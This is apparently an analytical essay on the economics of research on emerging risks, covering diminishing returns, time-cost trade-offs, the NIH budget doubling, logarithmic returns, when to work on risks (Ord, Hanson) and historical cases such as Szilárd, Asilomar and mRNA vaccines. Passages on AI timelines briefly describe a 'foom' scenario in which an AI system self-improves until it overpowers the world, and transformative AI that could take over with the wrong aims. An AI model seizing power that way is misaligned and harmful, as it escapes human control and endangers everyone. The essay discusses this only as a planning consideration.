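*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known evidence on $\phi$. It divides the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster. Growth per researcher has halved about every 13 years.

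Their title is easy to misread because they count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their finding means that $\phi$ is below 1, but it can still be positive. Their estimate for chips corresponds to a $\phi$ of 0.8, which means that earlier progress made it much easier to add transistors, but not easy enough for a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling them at the same pace. The estimates correspond to about −2.4 for the whole economy and as low as −6.2 for corn. These values also depend on how one measures knowledge, so the figure for chips can't be applied to vaccines.

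All of these estimates assume that $\lambda$ is 1. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on its true value, and that doubling a country's research within a year could cause more duplication than expanding it gradually. Surges are sudden increases, so long-run data may overstate how productive they are.

Other estimates vary widely. Earlier studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) put the exponent on research effort between 0.10 and 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge between 0.02 and 1.44. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found strong diminishing returns to research effort, with an average exponent of about 0.2. Many of these studies measure new knowledge by patents, which may be one reason their values of $\phi$ are so much higher than those based on economic growth.

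Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014. They got a $\lambda$ of 1.33, which would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows. But the standard error was 0.82, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below zero to almost 3. The estimate is so imprecise because productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, nearly 70 years of data give about as much information for telling the two exponents apart as three independent observations would. We can't even rule out from these data that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, although it seems more likely that research was poorly measured than that it had no effect.

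The amount of research is especially hard to measure in a new field. The number of full-time specialists can grow much faster than the number of people doing any related work, because there are almost no specialists at first. An estimate of $\lambda$ for an emerging risk would depend on which group is counted.

More recent evidence also challenges the idea that discoveries are getting harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. The average number of patents for a given amount of research rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady, but the productivity growth that patents didn't explain declined. Some of the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues attribute to research may therefore have other causes. However, firms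 may be patenting smaller inventions than they used to, so more patents may not mean more knowledge.

For research on a danger, $\lambda$ is probably below 1 when many people join at once. The evidence doesn't support choosing 0.5 over 0.3 or 0.8.

### What it costs to hurry

Studies of individual projects show more clearly why compressing research into less time is expensive. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) considers a problem with many possible solutions, each with a small chance of working. A manager who tries several at once can expect to finish sooner but spend more, which is known as the *time-cost trade-off*.

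Suppose each approach takes a year, costs $1 million and has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The team stops at the end of the first year in which an approach succeeds.

| Approaches tried at once | Expected time in years | Expected cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 |

Going from one approach to two saves almost five years for about $500,000, while going from ten to twenty saves less than five months for more than $7 million. The cost rises because the team has already paid for the other approaches by the time it learns that one of them works. Paying for many approaches may still be worthwhile if the danger is large, as it was when the American government backed six COVID-19 vaccines at once.

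Industry provides some evidence of this trade-off. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated trade-off curves for 29 new products and examined why haste was more expensive for some than for others. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a later study of 20 projects that used American technology to set up factories abroad, also found that less time meant higher costs. Shortening a project raised costs more when nobody had sold the technology before, which suggests that hurrying may be particularly expensive for an unfamiliar danger. But each project happened only once, so these curves depend on estimates of what it would have cost at a different speed. Another limitation is that firms had a fair idea how to complete these projects.

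In the 1960s, Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which fell behind schedule even though IBM kept adding programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers now call Brooks's law. The existing staff have to stop work to train the new ones. More people also have to keep each other informed, since a team of five contains 10 pairs of people and a team of 50 contains 1,225.

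Brooks based his law on experience and admitted that he was oversimplifying. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later tested it with a computer simulation of software projects. In the simulation, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but only sometimes delayed it further. In a 2016 study of 58 open-source projects, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found that average output per programmer fell as teams grew. This supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that extra people reduce total output.

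The law is most likely to hold when newcomers join near the end of a project whose parts depend closely on one another. MIT's Radiation Laboratory could keep growing because new groups could work on different radar sets. Rapid growth is less likely to slow a field that can divide its problem in a similar way.

### What happens when the money arrives suddenly?

Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For*, the increase didn't seem to produce "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research". The government then more or less froze the budget, so inflation reduced what it could buy.

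Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of doubling NIH's budget mixed at best. Academic medical centres expanded and hired many young researchers, often on salaries that depended on winning grants. NIH also had to spend each year's money within the year, which created pressure to award it quickly. When the growth stopped, more scientists were competing for limited grants and jobs. By NIH's figures, it funded about 30 per cent of applications for research project grants in 2003 and about 20 per cent in 2006.

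Much of this happened because the grants lasted several years. An agency that could pay for 1,000 four-year grants at a time would normally award 250 new ones each year, as 250 old ones ended. If its budget doubled in one year, it could award 1,250 that year. But over the next three years only the older grants would end, so it would go back to awarding 250 a year, even though universities may have hired people expecting many more. The NIH doubling took five years, so its swings were gentler, but the many grants awarded towards the end still used up money from later budgets.

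In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used the doubling of the NIH's budget to examine a plan to do the same for physics and related subjects. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, they argue that a rapid increase in research funding does much less for a country's competitiveness than a steady, long-term one.

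The NIH doubling is weaker evidence about $\lambda$ than about how institutions absorb money. Nobody knows what NIH would have achieved on a normal budget, and some medical research takes decades to help patients. The doubling was also a general expansion, without the single urgent goal of a wartime project. But it suggests that a government planning a surge should decide in advance what will happen to the new researchers when the surge ends.

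Some extra research money raises scientists' pay instead of funding more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, while the number of qualified people changes little when pay rises. Using American wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely linked to defence. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

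Higher pay for scientists also raises costs for companies that receive no government money, so they do less research of their own. Better pay may attract more students into science over a decade or two, which should reduce the problem, but not in time to help in a short crisis.

Extra money therefore brings proportionally fewer researchers, extra researchers bring proportionally less output, and the two effects compound. For example, a doubled budget might pay for only 50 per cent more researchers because salaries have risen. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, output then rises by only 22 per cent.

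### Problems of unknown difficulty

All of this concerns how fast a field produces knowledge, but with an emerging risk, people often want to know the chance that more work will solve the problem. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a simple way to estimate that chance when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

He assumed that a problem has a fixed difficulty, and that researchers solve it once they have put in that much work. If they are really ignorant of the difficulty, they may not know whether it is 100 researcher-years or 10,000. It is then reasonable to treat each doubling of the difficulty as about equally likely. If $x$ is the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and $y$ is the most, the chance of solving it with $z$ units of work is

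$$P(z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

When returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. The first 100 researcher-years give a 25 per cent chance of solving it, and the next 100 raise this to 32.5 per cent. After 1,000 researcher-years the chance is 50 per cent, and gaining another 7.5 points takes 1,000 more.

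These are the chances before anyone starts work. If researchers have already done $z$ units of work without success, they can rule out the easier possibilities, and Cotton-Barratt gives the chance that one more unit will solve the problem as

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

In the same example, the chance is about 1 in 690 after 100 researcher-years and about 1 in 4,600 after 1,000. It falls mainly because $z$ is in the denominator, so the value of extra work depends strongly on how much people have already done.

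The diminishing returns that $\lambda$ describes come from duplication, which a field can avoid by spreading the same work over more years. But logarithmic returns depend on the total amount of work, so they reduce the value of extra research time as well as extra researchers.

The formula stops being useful when people know more about the problem. Nobody had worked on a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2020, but spending $2 million instead of $1 million would obviously not have been enough to develop one and deliver it to billions of people. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar exception, in which a predictable part of the work sets a minimum for the total effort needed. A slow but certain method may also set a maximum. The formula also assumes that a solution exists and that $y$ is high enough. Either assumption could be wrong, as the long search for an HIV vaccine suggests.

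Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the argument to whole fields. A field contains many problems of different difficulty, and researchers tend to solve the easier ones first. If the field's resources grow exponentially, its results should grow only linearly. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had described this pattern in 1978, arguing that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. American approvals of new drugs have also followed it, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that there may be other reasons for that.

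He also shows how a funder could use the pattern. If medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 per cent increase in resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. The calculation assumes that research caused the entire improvement, but some of it may come from better housing or less smoking, so a funder would need a careful estimate of how much research contributed.

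### When returns rise at first

Cotton-Barratt expects his law not to hold in new fields, where returns may be higher. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. On a square-root curve, each doubling brings a larger gain than the one before, but each additional person still adds less than the last.

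Sometimes each additional person or year of research adds more than the one before. Bloom and colleagues found this in cancer research, where the years of life saved per published study rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. For breast cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from about 16 in the mid-1980s to less than one by 2006. Treatments depend on research from many earlier years, so the exact timing is doubtful, but the pattern fits a field that first develops good methods and later uses up its easiest opportunities.

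A tool that everyone can share can make returns rise. In 1984 American scientists reported a line of human cells in which HIV would keep growing. Laboratories could then produce the virus in large amounts, and regulators licensed the first blood test for it in 1985. In the research equation, a tool like this makes $\phi$ positive. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5, the field starts with 100 units of knowledge, and the number of researchers stays constant, with $\delta R^\lambda$ equal to 4. The field adds 44 units in the first year, 52 in the second, 60 in the third and 68 in the fourth.

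Some projects also need a minimum size before they produce anything useful, and many COVID-19 trials were too small. The American observatory LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting gravitational waves, then made its first detection in September 2015 after an expensive upgrade. Anyone judging the field by its results in 2010 would have concluded that more money was pointless. Similarly, a team may need a statistician, an engineer and a physician before any of them can do much.

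A field's first datasets can have a similar effect. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020 it held about 170,000, and Google DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The early structures were useful on their own, but they became much more valuable once there were enough to train a program like AlphaFold.

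In all these cases, a funder who looked only at the first results would have underestimated the value of adding another researcher. It is hard to tell at the time whether a young field is failing or about to become more productive. Asking its researchers what they lack can help. If they can name a missing instrument or dataset that would make many other projects possible, that is a better reason to expect rising returns than the field's newness.

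## Is work on a risk worth more early or late?

One reason to start work on a risk early is that later researchers can use the tools and datasets it produces. But people who start early may prepare for a danger that never comes, or for the wrong version of one that does. A funder who can pay for 100 researcher-years on a risk therefore has to choose when that work should happen.

### Ord's five considerations

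In his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord gave one reason to wait and four to begin soon.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the less people can tell about how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Suppose a city expects the sea to threaten it in fifty years. Engineers could design a barrier now, but by the time the city builds it, the port may have moved and better materials may exist. Their work might be far more useful if done forty years from now. Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific distant risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later.

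*Course setting* means checking whether the work is heading in the right direction. If a survey shows in the first year that the city's main danger is heavy rain, the engineers waste one year on barrier studies instead of twenty.

*Self-improvement* covers any lasting gain in what people or organisations can do. An engineer who learns at 25 to model floods can use the skill for forty years.

*Growth* is work that brings in more people or money. Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work, although a group that grows too quickly may lose its original aims or collapse.

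The last consideration, serial depth, favours an early start because some research has to go through many stages in order.

These five apply to different kinds of work, so they don't simply cancel out. Ord recommended spending the early years on training, recruitment, choosing priorities and other things that stay useful if the danger changes. He thought most research on specific risks could come later, except research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

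His two numbers, a tenth and a hundred, are guesses. The advice also depended on his 2014 estimate that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He suggested about a decade of mainly preparatory work. That decade has passed, so by his own reasoning, research on specific risks should now get a larger share.

### When nobody knows the date

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive is a reason to do more direct research early. If a danger might arrive in 10 years or in 40, only people working now can prepare for the earlier date, while people in the 2040s can still prepare for the later one.

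Diminishing returns strengthen this argument. With the logarithmic returns described in the previous section, the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total work done before the danger arrives. The table uses invented numbers to compare an extra researcher-year that helps only if the danger comes early with one that helps only if it comes late.

| | Danger in 10 years | Danger in 40 years |
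|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Total researcher-years if the field stays at 100 people | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Relative value of one more | 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 | 0.8 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0002 |
| Total researcher-years if the field later grows | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Relative value of one more | 0.0002 | 0.8 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00004 |

The early date is only a quarter as likely as the late one, but preparing for it is just as valuable if the field stays the same size, and five times as valuable if the field grows.

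Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to AI. He compared human-level AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives "later", in the following 50. The value of work on the first relative to the second is

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L}=\frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where $S$ stands for soon and $L$ for later, $p$ is the chance of each, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be, and $r$ is the total effort each problem will receive. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the soon problem about three times as valuable.

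That result is very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives about 0.1, and the highest about 150. The formula also assumes that extra work now doesn't affect how much others do later. In a second model, where work attracts more work, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the right answer was somewhere between the two models' results, and concluded only weakly that AI arriving soon deserved more attention.

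He also suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dates because they fear looking silly. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a danger comes soon, in 99 cases out of 100 the people who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

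### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people usually deal with problems best after the problems take concrete form. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction, when they would have known nothing that helped. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, adds that detailed knowledge of real systems has usually been the key to controlling them, and that money invested now would pay for much more analysis later.

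We can test the argument about money with simple arithmetic. Suppose invested money doubles in 25 years after inflation, and each dollar buys the same protection whenever it is spent. Waiting to spend the money is then better only if the danger will probably not arrive first.

| Chance that the danger arrives in any one year | Chance that it hasn't arrived after 25 years | Expected value of waiting, if spending now is worth 1 |
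|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 88 per cent | 1.76 |
| 1 per cent | 78 per cent | 1.56 |
| 3 per cent | 47 per cent | 0.93 |
| 5 per cent | 28 per cent | 0.55 |

So Hanson's case for waiting holds for distant dangers, even before accounting for nearsightedness, but not for dangers with a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. Even if the yearly chance is half a per cent, a funder should probably spend something now, because of diminishing returns.

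Hanson makes an exception for dangers that arrive abruptly. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) describes a scenario in which one small team's AI system improves itself so fast that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours or months. If this could happen soon, people would have to prepare beforehand, because they would have no weaker version to learn from. Hanson thinks this scenario is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small steps. For example, the speed of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply, calls the speed of such a takeover "a huge crux" of the disagreement.

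His exception covers many risks outside AI. Antibiotic resistance builds up over years, so doctors can watch it and adjust. A new virus can spread around the world in weeks, but even a pandemic may follow partial warnings, such as SARS and MERS, that researchers can learn from.

Hanson also objects to building a field of specialists long before anyone needs them. He would accept it if the time it took to build the field roughly matched the time until the danger. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so by this test it was too early to build a field for AI. Most forecasts are now much shorter.

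### Ord's "Broad Timelines"

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) asks how to plan for *transformative AI* when its arrival date is very uncertain. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range because well-informed people disagree so much. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, had an 80 per cent interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks, with a median of 2030.

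Slow projects can still be worthwhile when the range of possible dates for transformative AI is wide. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best option about half the time.

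Ord's essay also bears on Hanson's test. He recalls that about ten years earlier Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes ten years to build and the median date is twelve years away, the two periods roughly match, and Hanson's objection is much weaker.

Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but he worries that people who already specialise in AI risk may be focusing on this too much. One reader commented that most of these specialists should still concentrate on early dates. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work aimed at it usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes soon. The reader also put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50 per cent.

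They disagree about dates and about how well work on one scenario carries over to another. Past cases can help with the second question, because the people in them were also partly wrong about the form of the dangers they prepared for.

### Szilárd and the nuclear chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd is a standard example of someone who saw a danger early. In 1934, while living in London, he applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by each reaction trigger more reactions. He realised that it could be used to make a bomb. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936.

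Szilárd's patent achieved very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises a case study that Katja Grace wrote for it in *New report* (2015). According to this summary, it isn't clear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks he wanted official attention and funding. Other physicists had good reasons to ignore Szilárd. He knew of no reaction that would work, as Wellerstein points out in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, and he had planned to start his search with an element other than uranium. Nobody recognised nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

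The years of thinking did prepare Szilárd himself. When he heard about fission, he saw that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. He showed by experiment that fission released neutrons, and he asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published his own measurements in 1939. According to MIRI, that paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

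Szilárd's campaign had more success in 1940, when American physicists and journals began to withhold papers on fission. One withheld result was that very pure graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. MIRI concludes in its summary that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered, because the project was far behind the American one for other reasons.

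In 1939 Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In Wellerstein's account, their letter led to a small committee that paid for modest experiments, and the major effort began in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and convinced Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter. His account is more convincing than Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, which credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project.

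The lasting result was the practice of checking papers for dangerous information, which the wartime agencies took over and made much stricter. Wellerstein considers this Szilárd's most important contribution.

Early research can also bring a danger closer, a problem that Ord's five considerations don't cover. Physics World reports that Szilárd was later glad he hadn't begun his search for the chain reaction in Britain, because success might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

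### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Scientists call such a combination *recombinant DNA*. The next step was to put it into living bacteria, but Berg stopped the experiment after another scientist worried that those bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

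A much easier method arrived in 1973, and soon many laboratories could do this kind of work. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar in California recommended that the work continue under safety rules, and NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants. Laboratories had to use physical barriers to contain the organisms and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

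The danger scientists feared most from recombinant DNA turned out to be very small. They already knew that mutant organisms tend to be weak, and they later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. In 2008, Berg wrote that scientists had done countless recombinant DNA experiments with no known harm to public health.

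The rules may have prevented an accident, but they probably explain little of the good record, because NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s and laboratories then did far more experiments with fewer precautions. Such experiments can still be dangerous, especially when the starting organism already causes disease. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding a single gene to mousepox virus had made it kill even vaccinated mice.

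The suspension delayed three types of experiment for about seven months. The rules also made some later work slow and awkward. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a new company, avoided the strictest rules by making the gene from chemicals, and insulin produced by this method went on sale in 1982. So patients may not have waited much longer for it, although nobody knows what other work scientists gave up because of the rules.

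These costs seem reasonable for a danger that experts couldn't rule out. Most of the precautions were useful only against that danger. The main exception was better laboratory safety, which Berg and the geneticist George Church both told Grace was one of Asilomar's most important results.

The meeting also influenced later thinking about safety in a less helpful way. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* argues that the people who followed Asilomar came to equate safety with keeping organisms inside a laboratory. This view doesn't help with organisms meant for release, such as engineered crops.

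Asilomar fits Hanson's view better than most accounts suggest. The scientists acted once the technology existed and they could name the experiments that worried them. They also changed the rules as they learned more. If they had met in 1955, two years after the discovery of DNA's structure, they would have had little to discuss.

### Coronaviruses and mRNA before 2020

Moderna gave the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine to a volunteer 63 days after settling on its design. It could move that fast because other people had already answered most of the questions the designers faced.

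| Question in January 2020 | Answer that was already available |
|---|---|
| Which part of the virus should the vaccine contain? | The spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Work on SARS and MERS had shown that antibodies against it could block infection. |
| How can the spike keep the right shape? | Change two of its building blocks to proline, which is stiff. Researchers had done this for MERS by 2017. |
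| How can the body make the spike? | Give cells mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter it so that it caused less inflammation. |
| How can the mRNA get into cells? | Wrap it in tiny fat particles. American regulators had approved a drug that used such particles in 2018. |
| Can a factory make it, and can people tolerate it? | Moderna had been testing other mRNA vaccines in small human trials since 2015. |

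The second answer required the longest series of steps. The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against its final shape give less protection. In 2013, Barney Graham at NIH, the structural biologist Jason McLellan and their colleagues first solved a similar problem for RSV, a virus that is dangerous to infants. They and the structural biologist Andrew Ward then used improved electron microscopes to study the spike of a coronavirus that causes colds, and published its structure in 2016. From it they learned where to put the two prolines in the MERS spike. Each stage relied on the one before, so researchers given a large budget in January 2020 could hardly have done all this work in a few weeks.

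When China published the sequence of the new virus, designers could find the matching place in its spike and make the same two changes. By 13 January, NIH and Moderna had chosen the sequence for their vaccine, and on 7 February Moderna finished the first batch for human trials. The designers didn't first need to work out the structure of the new spike, try many versions of the protein or invent a way to deliver it. They still had to test the vaccine, first in animals while the factory was working and then in people.

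In 2003 the same NIH centre took about 20 months to get from the SARS sequence to a first injection. In 2016 the centre took less than four months for Zika, using a DNA vaccine instead of mRNA. The preparation therefore saved only a month or two before the first trial, compared with the time taken for Zika.

It probably did more for how well the vaccines worked. All four COVID-19 vaccines that American regulators authorised used the two prolines, and the two mRNA vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of illness in their first large trials. CureVac, a German company, used the prolines but unaltered mRNA, and its vaccine prevented only 48 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because CureVac's vaccine also used a lower dose and was tested against newer variants.

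Other vaccines used neither mRNA nor the prolines. AstraZeneca's won British approval four weeks after Pfizer's, and China approved a vaccine made from killed virus, a very old method, at about the same time. So the first vaccines might have come only weeks later without the proline and mRNA work, though they would probably have protected people less well. But the Oxford scientists behind AstraZeneca's vaccine had already tested a similar one against MERS, and the Chinese company Sinovac had tested one against SARS, so we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had prepared for a coronavirus.

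Coronavirus research before the pandemic was cheap. The figures from Head and colleagues add up to about $500 million for all coronavirus research from 2000 to 2017, while Operation Warp Speed spent more than $10 billion. Investors had put much more into mRNA companies, mainly for other purposes.

Almost none of these researchers were preparing for COVID-19. Karikó wanted to treat disease with mRNA, and the spike researchers wanted a vaccine against MERS, which still has no licensed vaccine. NIH and Moderna had planned to rehearse their pandemic response in 2020, but with Nipah virus, which is from a different family than coronaviruses. They chose the wrong virus, but most of the method still worked. If the pandemic had come from Nipah's family, the mRNA work would still have helped, but most of the spike work would not have.

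This supports Ord's preference for early work that can serve many purposes. It also supports the reader who thought that work on near dangers usually stays useful. MERS was already killing people, so researchers knew exactly what they were working on, and what they learned also applied to its relative.

### How rare are such cases?

In *Examples of early action on risks*, AI Impacts looked for early efforts against dangers that people only foresaw, and set strict conditions. People must have begun at least fifteen years before they expected the danger, and at a time when leading scientists weren't very concerned. The danger must be new and hard to predict, and the response must be useful only against that danger and give little feedback on whether it works.

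The list has four entries: Szilárd's patent, his secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs. Even these don't all fit well, since the first bomb exploded eleven years after the patent and only six after the letter. AI Impacts judged only how well each case fitted the conditions, not whether it succeeded.

The conditions exclude much of the most helpful early work. Work on mRNA has too many uses to qualify, and the Asilomar conference doesn't qualify because eminent scientists led it. We can therefore learn little about early work in general from the short list, but it does suggest that narrow efforts against distant dangers, with little support from other scientists, have few known successes.

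Other searches haven't found many more examples. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six cases, including Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar, in which private actors limited a technology's dangers with little government involvement. Grace asked Wellerstein whether he knew of others who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He mentioned people in 1945 who expected wars fought with nuclear rockets, but said they had done little except invest in the technology.

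AI Impacts asked whether people rarely prepare for distant dangers or often try and fail, but it couldn't answer from its list because failures are so hard to find. Suppose 100 groups prepare for distant dangers and five of them turn out to help. If historians write about all five successes and only five of the 95 failures, a reader will think that half of such efforts succeed. MIRI studied Szilárd because people already cited him as a success, and it gave the same reason for choosing Asilomar when it announced that study. Wellerstein half-jokingly defined a visionary as "a crank who later turns out to be correct", and the cranks who turn out to be wrong rarely get a case study.

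Some successes are also missing from the record, because an effort that removes a danger can look the same as one that prepared for a danger that never existed. Programmers fixed old software before the year 2000, little went wrong when the date changed, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

Even a well-documented case may have depended a lot on luck. In a study of how the atomic bomb came about, Ord (2022) warns that a world-changing technology might not develop the same way twice.

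A fairer test would take all the work on foreseen dangers from a year such as 1995 and track what came of each project. It would count the SARS vaccines that stopped after small trials as well as the work on the MERS spike protein. No such study seems to exist.

Early work can be a good investment even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a $10 million programme has a 1 in 50 chance of bringing a pandemic vaccine forward by a month, which would be worth $100 billion. Fifty such programmes would cost $500 million and produce one success on average, worth 200 times as much. They would still break even if only one in 10,000 succeeded. A funder could therefore make a sound decision with only a rough count of the failures, which the famous cases don't provide.

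## Is an estimate based on today's research effort a lower bound?

Someone who has to judge what an extra year before a danger is worth usually knows only how many people work on the danger today. The easy method is to assume that the same number will be working on it when the extra year comes. There is an argument that this gives a lower bound:

1. As a danger gets closer, research effort on it surges.
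2. An extra year just before the danger arrives would therefore contain more research than a year does now.
3. A year that contains more research is worth more.
4. So a value calculated from today's effort is too low.

If the argument is sound, a funder who finds a delay worthwhile at today's level of research effort doesn't need to forecast future effort. But premise 1 is a prediction about how people will behave, and premise 3 can be false when earlier researchers have already done the most useful work.

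### Do people usually react in time?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks people who predict disasters often forget how hard others will try to prevent them. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he calls this *sleepwalk bias*, because the forecaster assumes everyone else will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and fears about the Year 2000 computer bug.

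He gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts isn't very alarming, since everyone knows somebody will act. Anyone who wants action therefore has a reason to predict the disaster outright, and if the prediction alarms enough people, they act and it turns out to be wrong.

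An estimate that holds research effort at today's level may be wrong for the same reason. But Schubert's claim covers every kind of action, and a government can react to a danger by closing a border or banning a product without funding any research.

Readers replied with cases in which people did sleepwalk. Diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis that led to the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while it was still fighting Britain, although many of its generals had decided that it must never fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took large risks because they trusted the authorities to keep the economy stable. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases and claims only that people expect them more often than they happen. As one reader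 pointed out, settling that would take a representative sample of past predictions rather than a list of examples, and such a sample is hard to collect.

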